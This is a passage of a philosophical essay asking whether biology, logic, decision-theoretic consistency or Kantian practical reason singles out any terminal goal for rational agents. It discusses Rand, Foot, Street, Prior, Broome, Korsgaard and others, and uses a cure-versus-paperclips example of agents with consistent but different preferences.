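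Rand asks us to imagine an immortal, indestructible robot that moves about but that nothing can affect. It would have nothing to gain or lose, so she thinks it could have no values or goals. She then argues from the regress of ends that means must lead to some ultimate end, and that only life is an end in itself. She concludes that every organism's ultimate value is its own life.

Rand's claim about plants and animals is causal. She says that they automatically act to stay alive and can't act for their own destruction. That is false, since Pacific salmon die soon after swimming upriver to spawn, and a honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal. Selection favours survival only insofar as it helps spread an organism's genes. Rand thinks humans have to choose to value their lives, so her claim about them would have to be normative.

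The philosopher Robert Nozick, who shared some of Rand's political views, criticised her argument in "On the Randian Argument" (1971). He asks why the robot couldn't read Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, find it convincing and act on its values. Harry Binswanger, a defender of Rand, answered him in a 1977 letter, later published on Check Your Premises. Binswanger says that if the robot went around piling up stones, the piles would be no more its goal than its footprints, because neither would make a difference to it. He compares the robot to a heart, which pumps blood and makes a sound. He says pumping is the heart's function partly because it benefits the organism and the sound doesn't.

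But there is another way to tell the robot's goal from its side effects. If someone scatters the stones, the robot may gather them again, whereas it does nothing when rain washes away its footprints. We can then explain its behaviour as an attempt to make piles, without mentioning survival. A woman who became immortal would probably also keep wanting things. She might want to hear a particular song, or miss a friend who had moved away. And real robots break down, sometimes because of their own actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point in a passage that Check Your Premises quotes, and infers that such robots could have values.

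Nozick also questions the step from "only living things have values" to "life is a value". A thing can be necessary for something valuable without being valuable itself. Recovering from an illness requires having been ill, but that doesn't make illness worth having. Staying alive is necessary for most of what people want, so they have a reason to want it as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia passage mentions someone who regards her survival as a means to a life dedicated to the glory of God.

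Binswanger replies that no pursuit is neutral, because whatever we spend time on either helps to keep us alive or uses up energy that could have done so. Even if that is true, a mountaineer might agree that climbing is likely to shorten her life and still prefer to climb. Binswanger would say that climbing can't be a value for her unless it benefits her life, but that is what he needs to prove. In *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, Michael Huemer argues that Rand uses "value" in two senses. One is whatever someone acts to gain or keep, which includes the summit for the mountaineer. The other is something worth having, and Rand's definition gives us no reason to think that only life qualifies.

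Rand's standard is survival "qua man", meaning the life proper to a rational being, including productive work, rather than merely staying alive. Nozick asks how she reaches this standard, since some people live off others for their whole lives. Rand says that such parasites depend on producers and end up destroying themselves. Conjectures and Refutations' *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015) adds that a parasite has to deceive his host, which makes the host less able to support him. Binswanger argues instead that parasitism can't be a correct principle because it works only if other people don't follow it. That may be a good objection to parasitism, but it has little to do with survival, since a swindler can still live to ninety and die rich.

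More importantly, Binswanger admits that nobody is obligated to choose to live. He reads Rand as holding that the choice to live precedes morality and that all moral requirements depend on it. New Ideal's *No Tributes to Caesar*, another Objectivist account, likewise says that no moral "shoulds" apply without the desire to live. So on this interpretation, Rand's theory is a guide to living for people who want to live. Someone who doesn't want to live isn't making a mistake, and biology doesn't compel the goal of survival.

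### Flourishing

The British philosopher Philippa Foot thought that biology supplies norms that don't depend on anyone's choice. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she begins with statements such as "wolves hunt in packs". Such a statement describes the part that hunting in packs plays in how wolves feed themselves and raise their young, rather than how many wolves do it, so it can be true even if some wolves never hunt. Given that this is how wolves live, there is something wrong with a wolf that eats its share of the kill but doesn't join the hunt, just as there is something wrong with an oak that has weak roots.

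These judgements don't depend on our preferences, since a gardener may prefer a stunted oak to a healthy one. Foot defines a feature's function by the part it plays in the lives of the species' members now, not by its evolutionary history, so she isn't claiming that organisms ought to do whatever selection favoured.

She thinks we can evaluate human wills in the same way. Humans need to rely on each other and can't always force others to act, so we need practices such as promising. If a man sees no reason to keep a promise once breaking it becomes convenient, his will is defective, much as the lazy wolf is. Foot grants that human good is more varied than wolf good. For instance, an inability to have children is a defect in a human being, but choosing not to have them need not be. Her claim is plainly normative, because she knows that some people don't care about their promises.

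Unlike a wolf, a person can ask why he should be a good specimen of his species. John McDowell makes this objection in *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995) by imagining a wolf that acquires reason. It knows that wolves need to hunt together, but it wonders why it shouldn't doze while the others hunt and then share their food. Repeating that wolves hunt in packs doesn't answer its question. A man might likewise admit that he is a defective human being and be no more troubled by it than by being tone-deaf.

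Foot replies that this question usually assumes that a reason must serve the agent's desires, and she sees no justification for giving desires this authority. If a man knew that what he was doing would cause him terrible suffering next year and asked why he should care, most of us would think something was wrong with his practical reasoning, whatever he wanted. Foot thinks that ignoring a promise is the same kind of fault, because recognising certain considerations as reasons is part of reasoning well as a human being. If someone accepts that he has most reason to keep a promise and still asks why he should, she thinks there is nothing left for him to ask for.

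This is a good reply to someone who simply assumes that only desires give reasons. A follower of Hume, however, would deny that the man who ignores next year's suffering is making a mistake. And to show that good human reasoning includes respect for promises, Foot relies on facts about what human beings need. The man with the defective will can accept all of those facts and remain unmoved. (*Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) argues that constitutivism is itself a form of Aristotelianism and has to answer the same kind of question.)

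Even if Foot is right, her norms apply to humans as members of a species. Street points out that male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, and that the mothers are soon ready to mate with the killers. If lions acquired reason, Foot's method might imply that a male who spared the cubs was defective. Having reason might change what was good for lions, but unless it made their good the same as ours, what a rational agent ought to want would still depend partly on its species.

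### Evolution and the authority of our goals

Biology can still explain why humans have many of the goals they do. Street observes that people across many cultures think they have a reason to do what helps them survive, owe more to their own children than to strangers, and should return favours. Creatures with the opposite attitudes would run off cliffs and attack their own offspring, so they would leave few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some pull towards helping those who have groomed them or shared food.

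Street thinks that selection acted on simple tendencies, such as a bird's inclination to feed its chicks, and that in humans these tendencies then influenced what people came to judge good. She doesn't think it acted directly on considered judgements, which probably vary mostly because of culture and upbringing. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might think our own survival mattered only when it was useful to the community. Selection explains why such attitudes are common in a population, but not why a particular woman loves her son. Street admits that the evolutionary story is speculative, and she makes her argument conditional on its being roughly right.

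She argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or worth doing independently of anyone's attitudes. She asks realists how evolution's influence on our attitudes is related to these independent truths. If there is no relation, evolution has pushed our values around as wind and tides push a boat, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our values had ended up anywhere near the truth. Careful reflection wouldn't solve the problem, because we can test our values only against our other values, and evolution has influenced those too.

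The realist could say instead that our ancestors did better because they could recognise what was really valuable. Street thinks it is simpler to say that ancestors who thought they should look after their children tended to look after them, and so left more descendants, whether or not the judgement was true. This also explains attitudes that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group, which a realist can hardly explain by saying that our ancestors had noticed a truth.

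Some philosophers think realists can answer Street. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the main objections to a connection between moral attitudes and moral facts fail. *Tracking the Moral Truth* agrees with Street that selection itself doesn't track moral truth, but argues that individual organisms could still have evolved the ability to do so. Mathematics is a rough parallel, since people can prove theorems about very large numbers that were of no use to their ancestors. But a realist would still have to explain how we could discover independent truths about value when our reasoning about value must start from attitudes that evolution influenced.

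Street's argument doesn't imply that we should give up the goals evolution gave us. She thinks that breaking one's bones really is bad, because we take it to be bad and that attitude survives comparison with the rest of what we value. On her view, it doesn't matter how we came to have our attitudes. If a father learns that he loves his son because of natural selection, that alone gives him no reason either to stop or to carry on. He would have to consider what else he cares about. People who reject their bias against outsiders do so because of other things they value, and evolution helped to produce those values too.

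A rational social insect might care about its own survival only as a means to the good of its colony. On Street's view, it need not be mistaken. A realist could disagree, but only by arguing that the insect's life was worth caring about for its own sake, and how the insect evolved wouldn't settle whether it was.

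## Do logic and consistency single out a terminal goal?

A valid argument is valid for every rational agent, whatever its species or needs. So if a terminal goal followed from logic alone, or from the requirement that an agent's preferences be consistent, no agent could reject it without making a mistake in reasoning.

### From "is" to "ought"

The most direct method would be to deduce a terminal goal from facts. In Book 3 of the *Treatise*, Hume complains about moralists who seem to do this. They begin by establishing that God exists or by making observations about human affairs, using "is" and "is not", and then switch without warning to "ought" and "ought not". Hume thinks "ought" expresses something new, and he asks how anyone could deduce it from entirely different claims. Scholars disagree about whether he thought this was impossible or only unexplained. Philosophers now use "is-ought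 gap" for the stronger claim that no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what someone ought to do.

Suppose a doctor knows that penicillin will cure her patient's pneumonia and that nothing else will. It doesn't follow that she ought to give him penicillin. It does follow if we add that she ought to do whatever is necessary to cure him, but that premise contains an "ought", and anyone who doubts the conclusion can doubt the premise too.

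The logician Arthur Prior published a counterexample to the is-ought gap in "The Autonomy of Ethics" (1960). Its premise is that tea-drinking is common in England. Its conclusion is that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which follows because an "or" sentence is true whenever at least one of its parts is. If this conclusion is a claim about what ought to be done, then Prior has deduced an "ought" from an "is".

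Suppose instead that the "or" sentence is merely factual. Then it and another factual premise, that tea-drinking is not common in England, entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is certainly a claim about what ought to be done. So however we classify the "or" sentence, one of Prior's two arguments derives an "ought" claim from purely factual premises.

Prior's arguments are valid, but they can't give anyone a goal. Suppose someone believes "tea-drinking is common or I should shoot New Zealanders" only because she believes tea-drinking is common. To conclude that she should shoot New Zealanders, she would also need to believe that tea-drinking isn't common, and then she would lose her only reason for believing the "or" sentence. She could have another reason for believing it, but that reason would have to include something about how people ought to treat New Zealanders.

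The first argument would also remain valid if we replaced "ought to be shot" with "ought to receive a pension" or "are made of cheese", so the fact about tea supports shooting New Zealanders no more than it supports giving them pensions. The philosopher Charles Pigden proved a general version of this in 1989. If "ought" appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises, we can replace it with any other expression of the same grammatical type and the argument will still be valid.

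Logic does rule out some goals, or at least some plans. Nobody can draw a round square, so a person who sees this can't sensibly plan to draw one. But that leaves every goal that an agent could possibly achieve. (There is also the problem of Lewis Carroll's tortoise, who accepts the premises of a valid argument and still won't accept its conclusion.)

### What consistency requires of preferences

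Even if no goal follows from the facts, an agent's preferences might have to fit together in a way that leaves only one possible goal. Decision theory is the most precise account of how they should fit together. Morris and Ripstein write in *Practical Reason and Preference* that the traditional theory requires a rational agent to have a complete and transitive ranking of its ends. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two alternatives, and transitivity ensures that it always has at least one to put first.

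The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern extended this to choices under risk in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, first published in 1944. They considered preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A standard version of their theory has four axioms:

1. **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
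2. **Transitivity.** If the agent prefers L to M and M to N, it prefers L to N. The same goes for indifference.
3. **Continuity.** If the agent prefers L to M and M to N, there is some gamble between L and N that it finds exactly as good as M. For example, someone who prefers £100 to £10, and £10 to nothing, would be indifferent between £10 and some chance of £100.
4. **Independence.** If the agent prefers L to M, it also prefers a gamble between L and N to a gamble between M and N with the same odds. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

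Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies these axioms if and only if we can assign a number, called a utility, to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. To find these numbers, give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, the agent finds any outcome in between exactly as good as a lottery that gives the best outcome with some probability *p* and the worst outcome otherwise. That *p* is the outcome's utility. This method derives utilities from the agent's preferences, the reverse of Yudkowsky's penicillin example, where we started with utilities and worked out what the agent would choose.

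The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If a utility function *u* describes an agent's preferences, so does any function

u' = au + b,

where *a* is greater than 0, and no other function does. Temperature scales are similar, since we can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. The utility function is therefore unique, apart from the choice of scale, for a particular agent. That doesn't mean it is the same for all agents.

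### A cure or paperclips

Suppose two agents care about three outcomes: a cure for a disease, a large pile of paperclips, and nothing. Each has to choose between a certain cure and a gamble with a 50% chance of paperclips and a 50% chance of nothing.

| | Utility of cure | Utility of paperclips | Utility of nothing | Expected utility of sure cure | Expected utility of 50% chance of paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
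| Agent 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Agent 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Agent 1 takes the cure and agent 2 gambles on the paperclips. If we multiplied all of agent 1's utilities by 100 and added 7, the cure would score 107 and the gamble 12, so agent 1 would still take the cure. No such rescaling could turn agent 1 into agent 2, because multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant never reverses the order of two options.

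Both agents satisfy all four axioms. Their preferences are complete and transitive because they follow the order of the numbers. They satisfy continuity, since agent 2 is indifferent between a sure cure and a 10% chance of paperclips, and agent 1 is indifferent between sure paperclips and a 10% chance of a cure. They satisfy independence because adding the same chance of a third outcome to two gambles adds the same amount to the expected utility of each.

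The axioms don't refer to cures, paperclips or any other particular outcome, so swapping "cure" and "paperclips" throughout any consistent set of preferences produces another consistent set. No proof from the axioms alone could show that a cure is better than paperclips, because the same proof with the words swapped would show the opposite.

An agent could even be indifferent between all outcomes. Its utility function would assign the same number to all of them, and the agent would satisfy every axiom without having any goal.

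Some people doubt axioms such as completeness, because a person who can't decide between careers in law and music may not be indifferent between them. A small pay rise in one might not settle the matter. But dropping an axiom would only make the theory more permissive, so it wouldn't help to show that agent 2 is irrational.

Agent 2 wants paperclips, and its utility function is our description of how much it prefers some outcomes to others. So the fact that both agents maximise expected utility doesn't mean they share a terminal goal. They both maximise utility only in the sense that two people walking in opposite directions are both walking forwards. Both agents might also want money or electricity as means to their different goals, which is an example of instrumental convergence.

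Rational agents need not share consistency as a goal, even if they ought to be consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers think we ought to be rationally coherent just as we ought to care for our children, but a person can meet a standard without aiming to meet it. Most people speak their native language grammatically because they want to say something, not because they want to be grammatical. Similarly, agent 1 can have consistent preferences because it wants a cure and thinks clearly about how to get one.

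### Paying to go round in a circle

The best-known argument for transitivity is that an agent with intransitive preferences could lose money for nothing. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, gives the example of John, who prefers tiramisu to panna cotta and panna cotta to cannoli. Transitivity requires him to prefer tiramisu to cannoli, so his preferences would be intransitive if he preferred cannoli to tiramisu.

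John has a tiramisu. A waiter offers him cannoli for the tiramisu and a penny, and John accepts because he prefers cannoli. The waiter then offers him panna cotta for the cannoli and another penny, and John accepts again. Finally, John pays a third penny to exchange the panna cotta for a tiramisu. He now has the dessert he started with and three pence less, and the waiter can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

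The argument has well-known difficulties. If John sees where the trades are leading, he can refuse the first one. Defenders of the argument have devised more complicated pumps for agents who plan ahead, and whether these work is still controversial. The argument also works only if John cares about money or something he could buy with it, because otherwise the waiter isn't taking anything he values.

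Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't tell John which dessert to prefer. He can remove the circle by reversing any one of his three preferences:

- If he comes to prefer tiramisu to cannoli, his ranking is tiramisu, panna cotta, cannoli.
- If he comes to prefer panna cotta to tiramisu, his ranking is panna cotta, cannoli, tiramisu.
- If he comes to prefer cannoli to panna cotta, his ranking is cannoli, tiramisu, panna cotta.

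Each of the three desserts comes first in one of these rankings, and none of the rankings can be pumped.

John's other goals may favour one way of making his preferences consistent, just as Fehige's smoker had a reason to lose his desire for cigarettes because he wanted to live a long time. If John were allergic to nuts and cannoli contained them, he might put cannoli last, but only because he wanted to stay well. An agent with the same allergy who wanted to be ill could make its preferences consistent by putting cannoli first.

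### Maurice's holidays

The philosopher John Broome thinks that consistency requires more than this. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome 1993) distinguishes two kinds of Humean. An extreme Humean believes that no preferences are irrational. A moderate Humean thinks that no single preference is irrational on its own, but that some combinations are. For example, she thinks it irrational to have intransitive preferences, or to prefer the means to a result the agent considers worse, unless the agent also cares about the means themselves. Most people who accept decision theory and reject objective values are moderate Humeans, at least roughly, but Broome argues that their position is unstable.

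His example is Maurice, who is choosing how to spend a holiday. Given two options at a time, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences seem to go in a circle, like John's.

Maurice denies that they do. He says that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, whereas there is nothing cowardly about turning down Rome. So there are really two outcomes in which he stays at home, and his ranking is:

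1. staying at home, having turned down Rome
2. visiting Rome
3. mountaineering
4. staying at home, having turned down mountaineering.

This ranking is perfectly transitive.

Redescribing outcomes in this way is often reasonable. Mamou discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest chooses one of two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for his host. He chooses a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But given the two apples, he politely takes the small one. Nobody would call him irrational, because taking the big apple is rude only when it leaves his host with the small one.

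But anyone can do this. Suppose John says that cannoli when he could have had tiramisu is a different outcome from cannoli when he could have had panna cotta, and makes the same distinction for the other two desserts. He now has six outcomes instead of three, and each appears in only one of his choices. Transitivity applies only when two preferences have an outcome in common, as panna cotta originally linked tiramisu to cannoli, so John's choices can no longer violate it. John can also answer the money pump argument by saying that the tiramisu he ended up with is better than the one he started with, because he turned down something different to get it.

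So transitivity is an empty requirement unless something limits which distinctions between outcomes agents can use. Broome suggests two possible rules. Under the first, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under the second, agents can divide outcomes as finely as they like, but reason requires them to be indifferent between two outcomes unless the difference justifies a preference. Either rule could stop John from using his distinction, and would let Maurice use his if avoiding cowardice is a good enough reason for a preference.

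A Humean seems unable to accept either rule. Humeans believe that no preference is irrational on its own, but both rules imply that preferring one outcome to another is irrational when the difference between them doesn't justify it, whatever else the agent prefers. Broome concludes that a moderate Humean has to become an extreme one or stop being a Humean.

### Can a Humean limit the redescriptions?

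A natural reply is that Maurice's distinction is legitimate if he really cares about it, even if he has no good reason to. Dreier (1996) defends a version of this in *Rational preference*. He would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he cares about what he would be turning down. If Maurice hadn't noticed that his preferences went in a circle, or noticed but didn't care about the difference between the two ways of staying at home, then his preferences are irrational. This test limits redescription without forbidding anyone to care about anything.

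Dreier proposes to test this by asking Maurice to compare mountaineering with staying at home having turned down Rome. If he prefers staying at home, cowardice explains the apparent circle. But nobody could offer Maurice that choice, because if mountaineering were available, staying at home would mean turning it down. Economists often define preferences by choices. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, adopts for convenience the definition that a person prefers A to B if she would choose A when she had a choice between them, which is hard to apply when she could never have that choice.

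There may be indirect evidence, though. If Maurice would rather stay at home without looking like a coward than go mountaineering, he should be willing to pay a little to stop his friends from inviting him to the mountains. Someone who didn't care about cowardice would have no reason to pay. (The test fails if Maurice thinks that dodging invitations is cowardly as well.)

Mamou has a different objection to Dreier's test. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for other reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to staying at home, and she loves Rome even more. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she feels homesick. She may well prefer mountaineering to staying at home having turned down Rome, so she fails the test, yet she doesn't seem irrational.

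But Mauricette's case only shows that the test is applied to the wrong outcome. She cares about the difference between two visits to Rome, not between two ways of staying at home. Once we distinguish the two visits, her ranking is transitive: Rome after turning down the mountains, then mountaineering, then home, then Rome after turning down home. Mamou says that extending the test to every such distinction would demand too much of agents. Perhaps it would if they had to run through all the comparisons before every choice. But a Humean needs only to say that the right distinctions are the ones the agent cares about, however we discover them.

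Mamou's own defence of moderate Humeanism is that decision theory takes a description of the agent's choice for granted. A textbook problem about betting on the colour of a ball, for example, assumes that the person cares about the money and not the ball's beauty. If "home", "Rome" and "mountaineering" describe everything Maurice cares about, his preferences are irrational. If they leave out his fear of looking like a coward, the theory hasn't yet been applied to his actual problem. Maurice can't claim that both descriptions are complete. Mamou thinks we need a separate theory to identify the right description, and he admits that an argument against Humeanism might succeed there. So his defence is incomplete without something like Dreier's view that what the agent cares about determines the right description.

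An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman is a harder test for that view. They told participants that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. Most preferred a programme that would save 200 to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. But when the same programmes were described in terms of deaths, most preferred the gamble to the programme in which 400 would die. A person could make these preferences consistent by saying that 200 people being saved is a different outcome from 400 people dying, although the same people live and die in both.

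It seems that reason ought to forbid this distinction, as Broome's rules would. A Humean can say that most people would be embarrassed to learn that the two descriptions were equivalent, because they care about the lives and not the wording. Their preferences are therefore inconsistent given what they care about. But if someone cared about the wording for its own sake, the Humean would have to accept that his preferences were consistent, however bizarre. This counts against the view, but Humeans already accept the same kind of conclusion about the man who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. So I don't think Broome has shown that their position is unstable.

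### What Broome's argument would add

If Broome is right, some preferences are irrational regardless of what else an agent wants, so strict instrumentalism is false. But his argument shows only that there must be some rule about which differences can justify a preference, not what that rule is. A modest rule would be enough to make transitivity meaningful again. For example, it might be irrational to care which option we turned down, except when the choice involves something like cowardice or politeness.

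Agents 1 and 2 could both obey that rule. Agent 2 wants paperclips regardless of what it had to turn down to get them, and it can be indifferent between outcomes that contain the same number of paperclips. A stricter rule might also forbid preferences based on the day of the week, such as those of Derek Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Agent 2 could obey the stricter rule too, by valuing Tuesday's paperclips as much as Wednesday's.

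Only a much stricter rule would count against agent 2, such as one on which the number of paperclips in the world can never justify a preference. The example of Maurice's holidays doesn't support such a rule. Its proponents would have to argue that paperclips aren't worth wanting for their own sake, and agent 2 could accept every axiom of decision theory and still disagree. The rule would also let agents devote themselves to chocolate, surgery or proving theorems, unless a further argument showed that those weren't worth wanting either.

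## Does using practical reason commit an agent to an end?

An agent could satisfy every axiom of decision theory without ever asking what it should do. Philosophers influenced by Immanuel Kant think that anyone who does ask has already accepted more than a requirement to be consistent. If they are right, an agent that deliberates can't coherently reject certain ends, even if those ends don't follow from logic alone.

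In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant distinguishes hypothetical imperatives from categorical ones. A hypothetical imperative applies to someone because of an end he has. If you want to be in Lisbon by noon, you ought to take the Lisbon train, but you can escape this "ought" by giving up the trip. A categorical imperative applies whatever a person's ends are. Kant thought moral requirements were categorical, so a man who has promised to repay a loan is still obliged to repay it even if he doesn't care about doing so. Kant also thought they were requirements of reason, so if the man kept the money, he would be acting irrationally as well as badly.

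Most philosophers find hypothetical imperatives less mysterious than categorical ones, and many accept only the former. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that this position is unstable, because reason can't require us to take the means to our ends unless it also requires us to have certain ends.

### Korsgaard's argument about means

Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, a paper first published in 1997, asks why anyone ought to take the means to their ends. Her argument against the instrumentalist runs roughly as follows:

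1. A principle can guide an agent only if the agent could violate it.
2. The instrumentalist thinks that an agent ought to take the means to its ends, whatever they are.
3. If an agent's ends are just whatever it actually pursues, it can't violate this principle, because anything it does counts as following it.
4. So the instrumentalist has to distinguish an agent's ends from what it actually pursues. Its ends might be what it has reason to want, or they might be what it "really wants", as opposed to what it wants at the moment.
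5. Either way, the instrumentalist has to say that the agent ought to pursue those ends, even when it is tempted not to.
6. This "ought" is about ends and not means. So reason can require us to take the means to our ends only if it also requires us to pursue certain ends.

Hubin (2001) defends instrumentalism in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, but he agrees that we can't infer an agent's ends from its behaviour. He imagines Arnold at a spa that charges a dollar to enter each room. Arnold goes from the Jacuzzi to the sauna, then to the pool, then back to the Jacuzzi. He ends up where he started and three dollars poorer, like John after his trades with the waiter. Nobody would call Arnold irrational, but we couldn't distinguish him from John by behaviour alone.

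Hubin thinks the instrumentalist can easily make the distinction in step 4, by identifying an agent's ends with what the agent values for its own sake. For example, Amelia wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She tries to keep the peace because she thinks this will eventually help, but only standing up to her mother would. So she is pursuing something that doesn't serve her end, and an instrumentalist can advise her to stop without having to decide whether a healthy relationship with her mother is worth having.

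Hubin rejects step 5. Almost everyone agrees that a reason to pursue an end is also a reason to take the means to it. Instrumentalists add that reasons start with whatever the agent values. Korsgaard is right that this second claim isn't about means. She thinks it therefore needs its own justification, since an end that Amelia had no reason to pursue couldn't give her a reason to do anything else.

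### Where reasons come from

Hubin answers with a comparison from the philosophy of law. A parking regulation may be legally valid because a minister made it under an Act of Parliament, and the Act is valid because Parliament passed it. Both depend on a basic rule that whatever Parliament passes is law. The jurist Hans Kelsen thought that we have to presuppose the basic rule's validity. H. L. A. Hart thought that the rule is neither valid nor invalid. People accept it, and calling any other law valid means that it passes the rule's tests. Asking whether the basic rule is valid is like asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris is really a metre long.

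On Hubin's view, terminal goals are like Hart's basic rule. Amelia values a healthy relationship with her mother, and this is a brute fact, neither rational nor irrational in itself. Calling an action rationally advisable for her just means that it is suitably related to such facts. The instrumentalist therefore doesn't need a further principle that Amelia ought to pursue what she values.

Hubin accepts some uncomfortable consequences of this reply. If a committed Nazi has a reason to do something in this sense, it doesn't follow that anyone should encourage him, and Hubin would urge him not to do it. Hubin also has no further answer for someone who asks why she should care about what is rationally advisable. A Kantian will object that he is now merely describing people's psychology instead of explaining the requirement. But Korsgaard was trying to show that the instrumentalist had already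 accepted a requirement to pursue certain ends. If "you ought to" means only "this would serve what you value", the instrumentalist can advise Amelia without accepting any such requirement.

Even if step 5 were correct, it would not single out a terminal goal. If reason required people to pursue what they really want, Amelia would have to pursue a better relationship with her mother and Kate would have to pursue surgery, but they already have these goals. Korsgaard needs another argument to show which ends reason requires.

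### Can anyone violate the instrumental principle?

Finlay's reply in *Against All Reason* is more radical. He accepts Korsgaard's first step but uses it to argue that there is no instrumental principle for her to explain. He thinks a genuine requirement of reason must be possible to violate and reasonable to expect people to follow, and that no version of the instrumental principle meets both conditions.

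A principle that we ought to take the necessary means to whatever we want would be unreasonable. If a man plans to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary, then discovers that he could get one only by stealing it, he can surely give up the plan without being irrational. And a woman who believes that only slaughtering half the world's population would achieve world peace shouldn't have to stop valuing peace. Finlay therefore settles on a principle about intentions rather than wants: if you intend an end and believe that some action is necessary to achieve it, you ought to intend the action or stop intending the end.

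That is reasonable, but Finlay thinks it is also impossible to violate. Suppose someone in a dark room intends to find his kitten so that he doesn't step on it, and believes that he has to turn on the light to do so. As long as he intends to find the kitten this way, his plans will be directed at turning on the light. If they aren't, he no longer intends to find it. (He may know that the light will also startle his fish, but he doesn't intend to startle them, because that isn't a means to finding the kitten.)

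The obvious counterexample is a smoker who resolves never to smoke again and then lights a cigarette. Finlay can't imagine him doing this while he still intends never to smoke again. He may have given up his resolution, or replaced it with a new one that this cigarette will be the last. He may well still wish he didn't smoke, but that is different from intending not to. Korsgaard describes a woman who is determined to get over her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror. Finlay thinks that by then she no longer intends to ride one.

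This is harder to claim about every case. Suppose a man intends to finish his tax return by Friday and knows he must find his receipts tonight, but watches television instead. On Finlay's view, he must have stopped intending to finish it on time or forgotten that he needs the receipts tonight. Perhaps he has, but he would probably deny both. Finlay acknowledges that people have intentions they aren't thinking about, and can neglect what those intentions require. He suggests that these are failures of memory, or that the person doesn't really have the intention at that moment. Neither explanation is very convincing if the man remembers his tax return the whole time he is watching.

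Finlay's explanation of ordinary advice doesn't depend on whether he is right about this. If someone watching a crime documentary says that the murderer should have used a gun, she means that a gun would have served the murderer's purpose. She isn't endorsing that purpose or claiming that murderers are rationally required to be efficient. This is close to Hubin's view, although Hubin allows that people can be instrumentally irrational and Finlay doesn't.

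Kantians also use the instrumental principle to make a more modest argument. If reason can require us to take the means to our ends, whether or not we want to be rational, then it is not absurd to suppose that reason requires other things regardless of what we want. That is a fair reply to someone who dismisses categorical imperatives as too strange to exist. But it shows only that such a requirement is possible, and a Kantian still has to identify one.

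### Kant's argument for humanity

Kant's candidate is respect for humanity. By "humanity" he means the capacity to set ends and pursue them rationally, so a rational being of any species would have it. He argues in the *Groundwork* that a categorical imperative must be based on something with absolute worth, which he calls an end in itself. He claims that each of us necessarily regards our own existence as an end in itself, and that every other rational being does so for the same reason. He concludes that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means.

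Kant's argument takes up only a few lines. Korsgaard's reconstruction fills it in:

1. When I rationally choose an end, I treat it as good.
2. Most of the things I choose aren't good independently of anyone's interest in them. They are good because someone chooses them.
3. So when I pursue my ends, I treat my own choice as what makes them good.
4. I can do this only if I regard my capacity to choose, which is my humanity, as valuable in itself.
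5. You have the same capacity, so I must regard your humanity as valuable in itself too.

Suppose a woman collects stamps. Small pieces of coloured paper don't seem worth collecting in themselves, so if her collection is worth the trouble, that must be because she cares about it. Korsgaard thinks the woman couldn't believe that her caring makes the collection worthwhile if she thought she herself didn't matter.

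Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, thinks that none of these conclusions follows as it stands. For a start, someone might regard his action as rational without regarding his end as good. A man who eats chocolate because he likes it needn't have an opinion on whether eating it is good. A follower of Hume would reject step 1 for this reason.

Langton also questions step 4, because the source of a good thing need not be good itself. Chicken manure can produce good roses, war can produce good poets, and people who paint things blue need not be blue.

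Langton admits that this argument is a little hasty, because manure helps to bring roses into existence but isn't what makes them good. She also mentions a reply by the Kant scholar Allen Wood, who compares our capacity to choose to an authority. Wood argues that if we accept someone's recommendations as authoritative, we must respect the person who makes them.

This seems right about a doctor, whose recommendations we follow because she knows about illness. But a doctor doesn't make a treatment effective by recommending it. Wood can use the comparison because he thinks reason recognises values that already exist. As Langton points out, this makes his defence hard for Korsgaard to use. On Korsgaard's view, choosing is more like conferring a knighthood. A queen can make people knights without being a knight, and her subjects can accept the new knights as knights without admiring her.

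### Does humanity get its value from us?

Much as Socrates asks about piety and the gods' love in Plato's *Euthyphro*, Langton asks whether we value human beings because they are valuable, or whether they are valuable because we value them. Korsgaard came to prefer the second answer, on which we confer value on ourselves as well as on the things we choose. Langton's main objection is that this answer makes our value subjective and abandons Kant's central claim that humanity has a worth that depends on nothing else.

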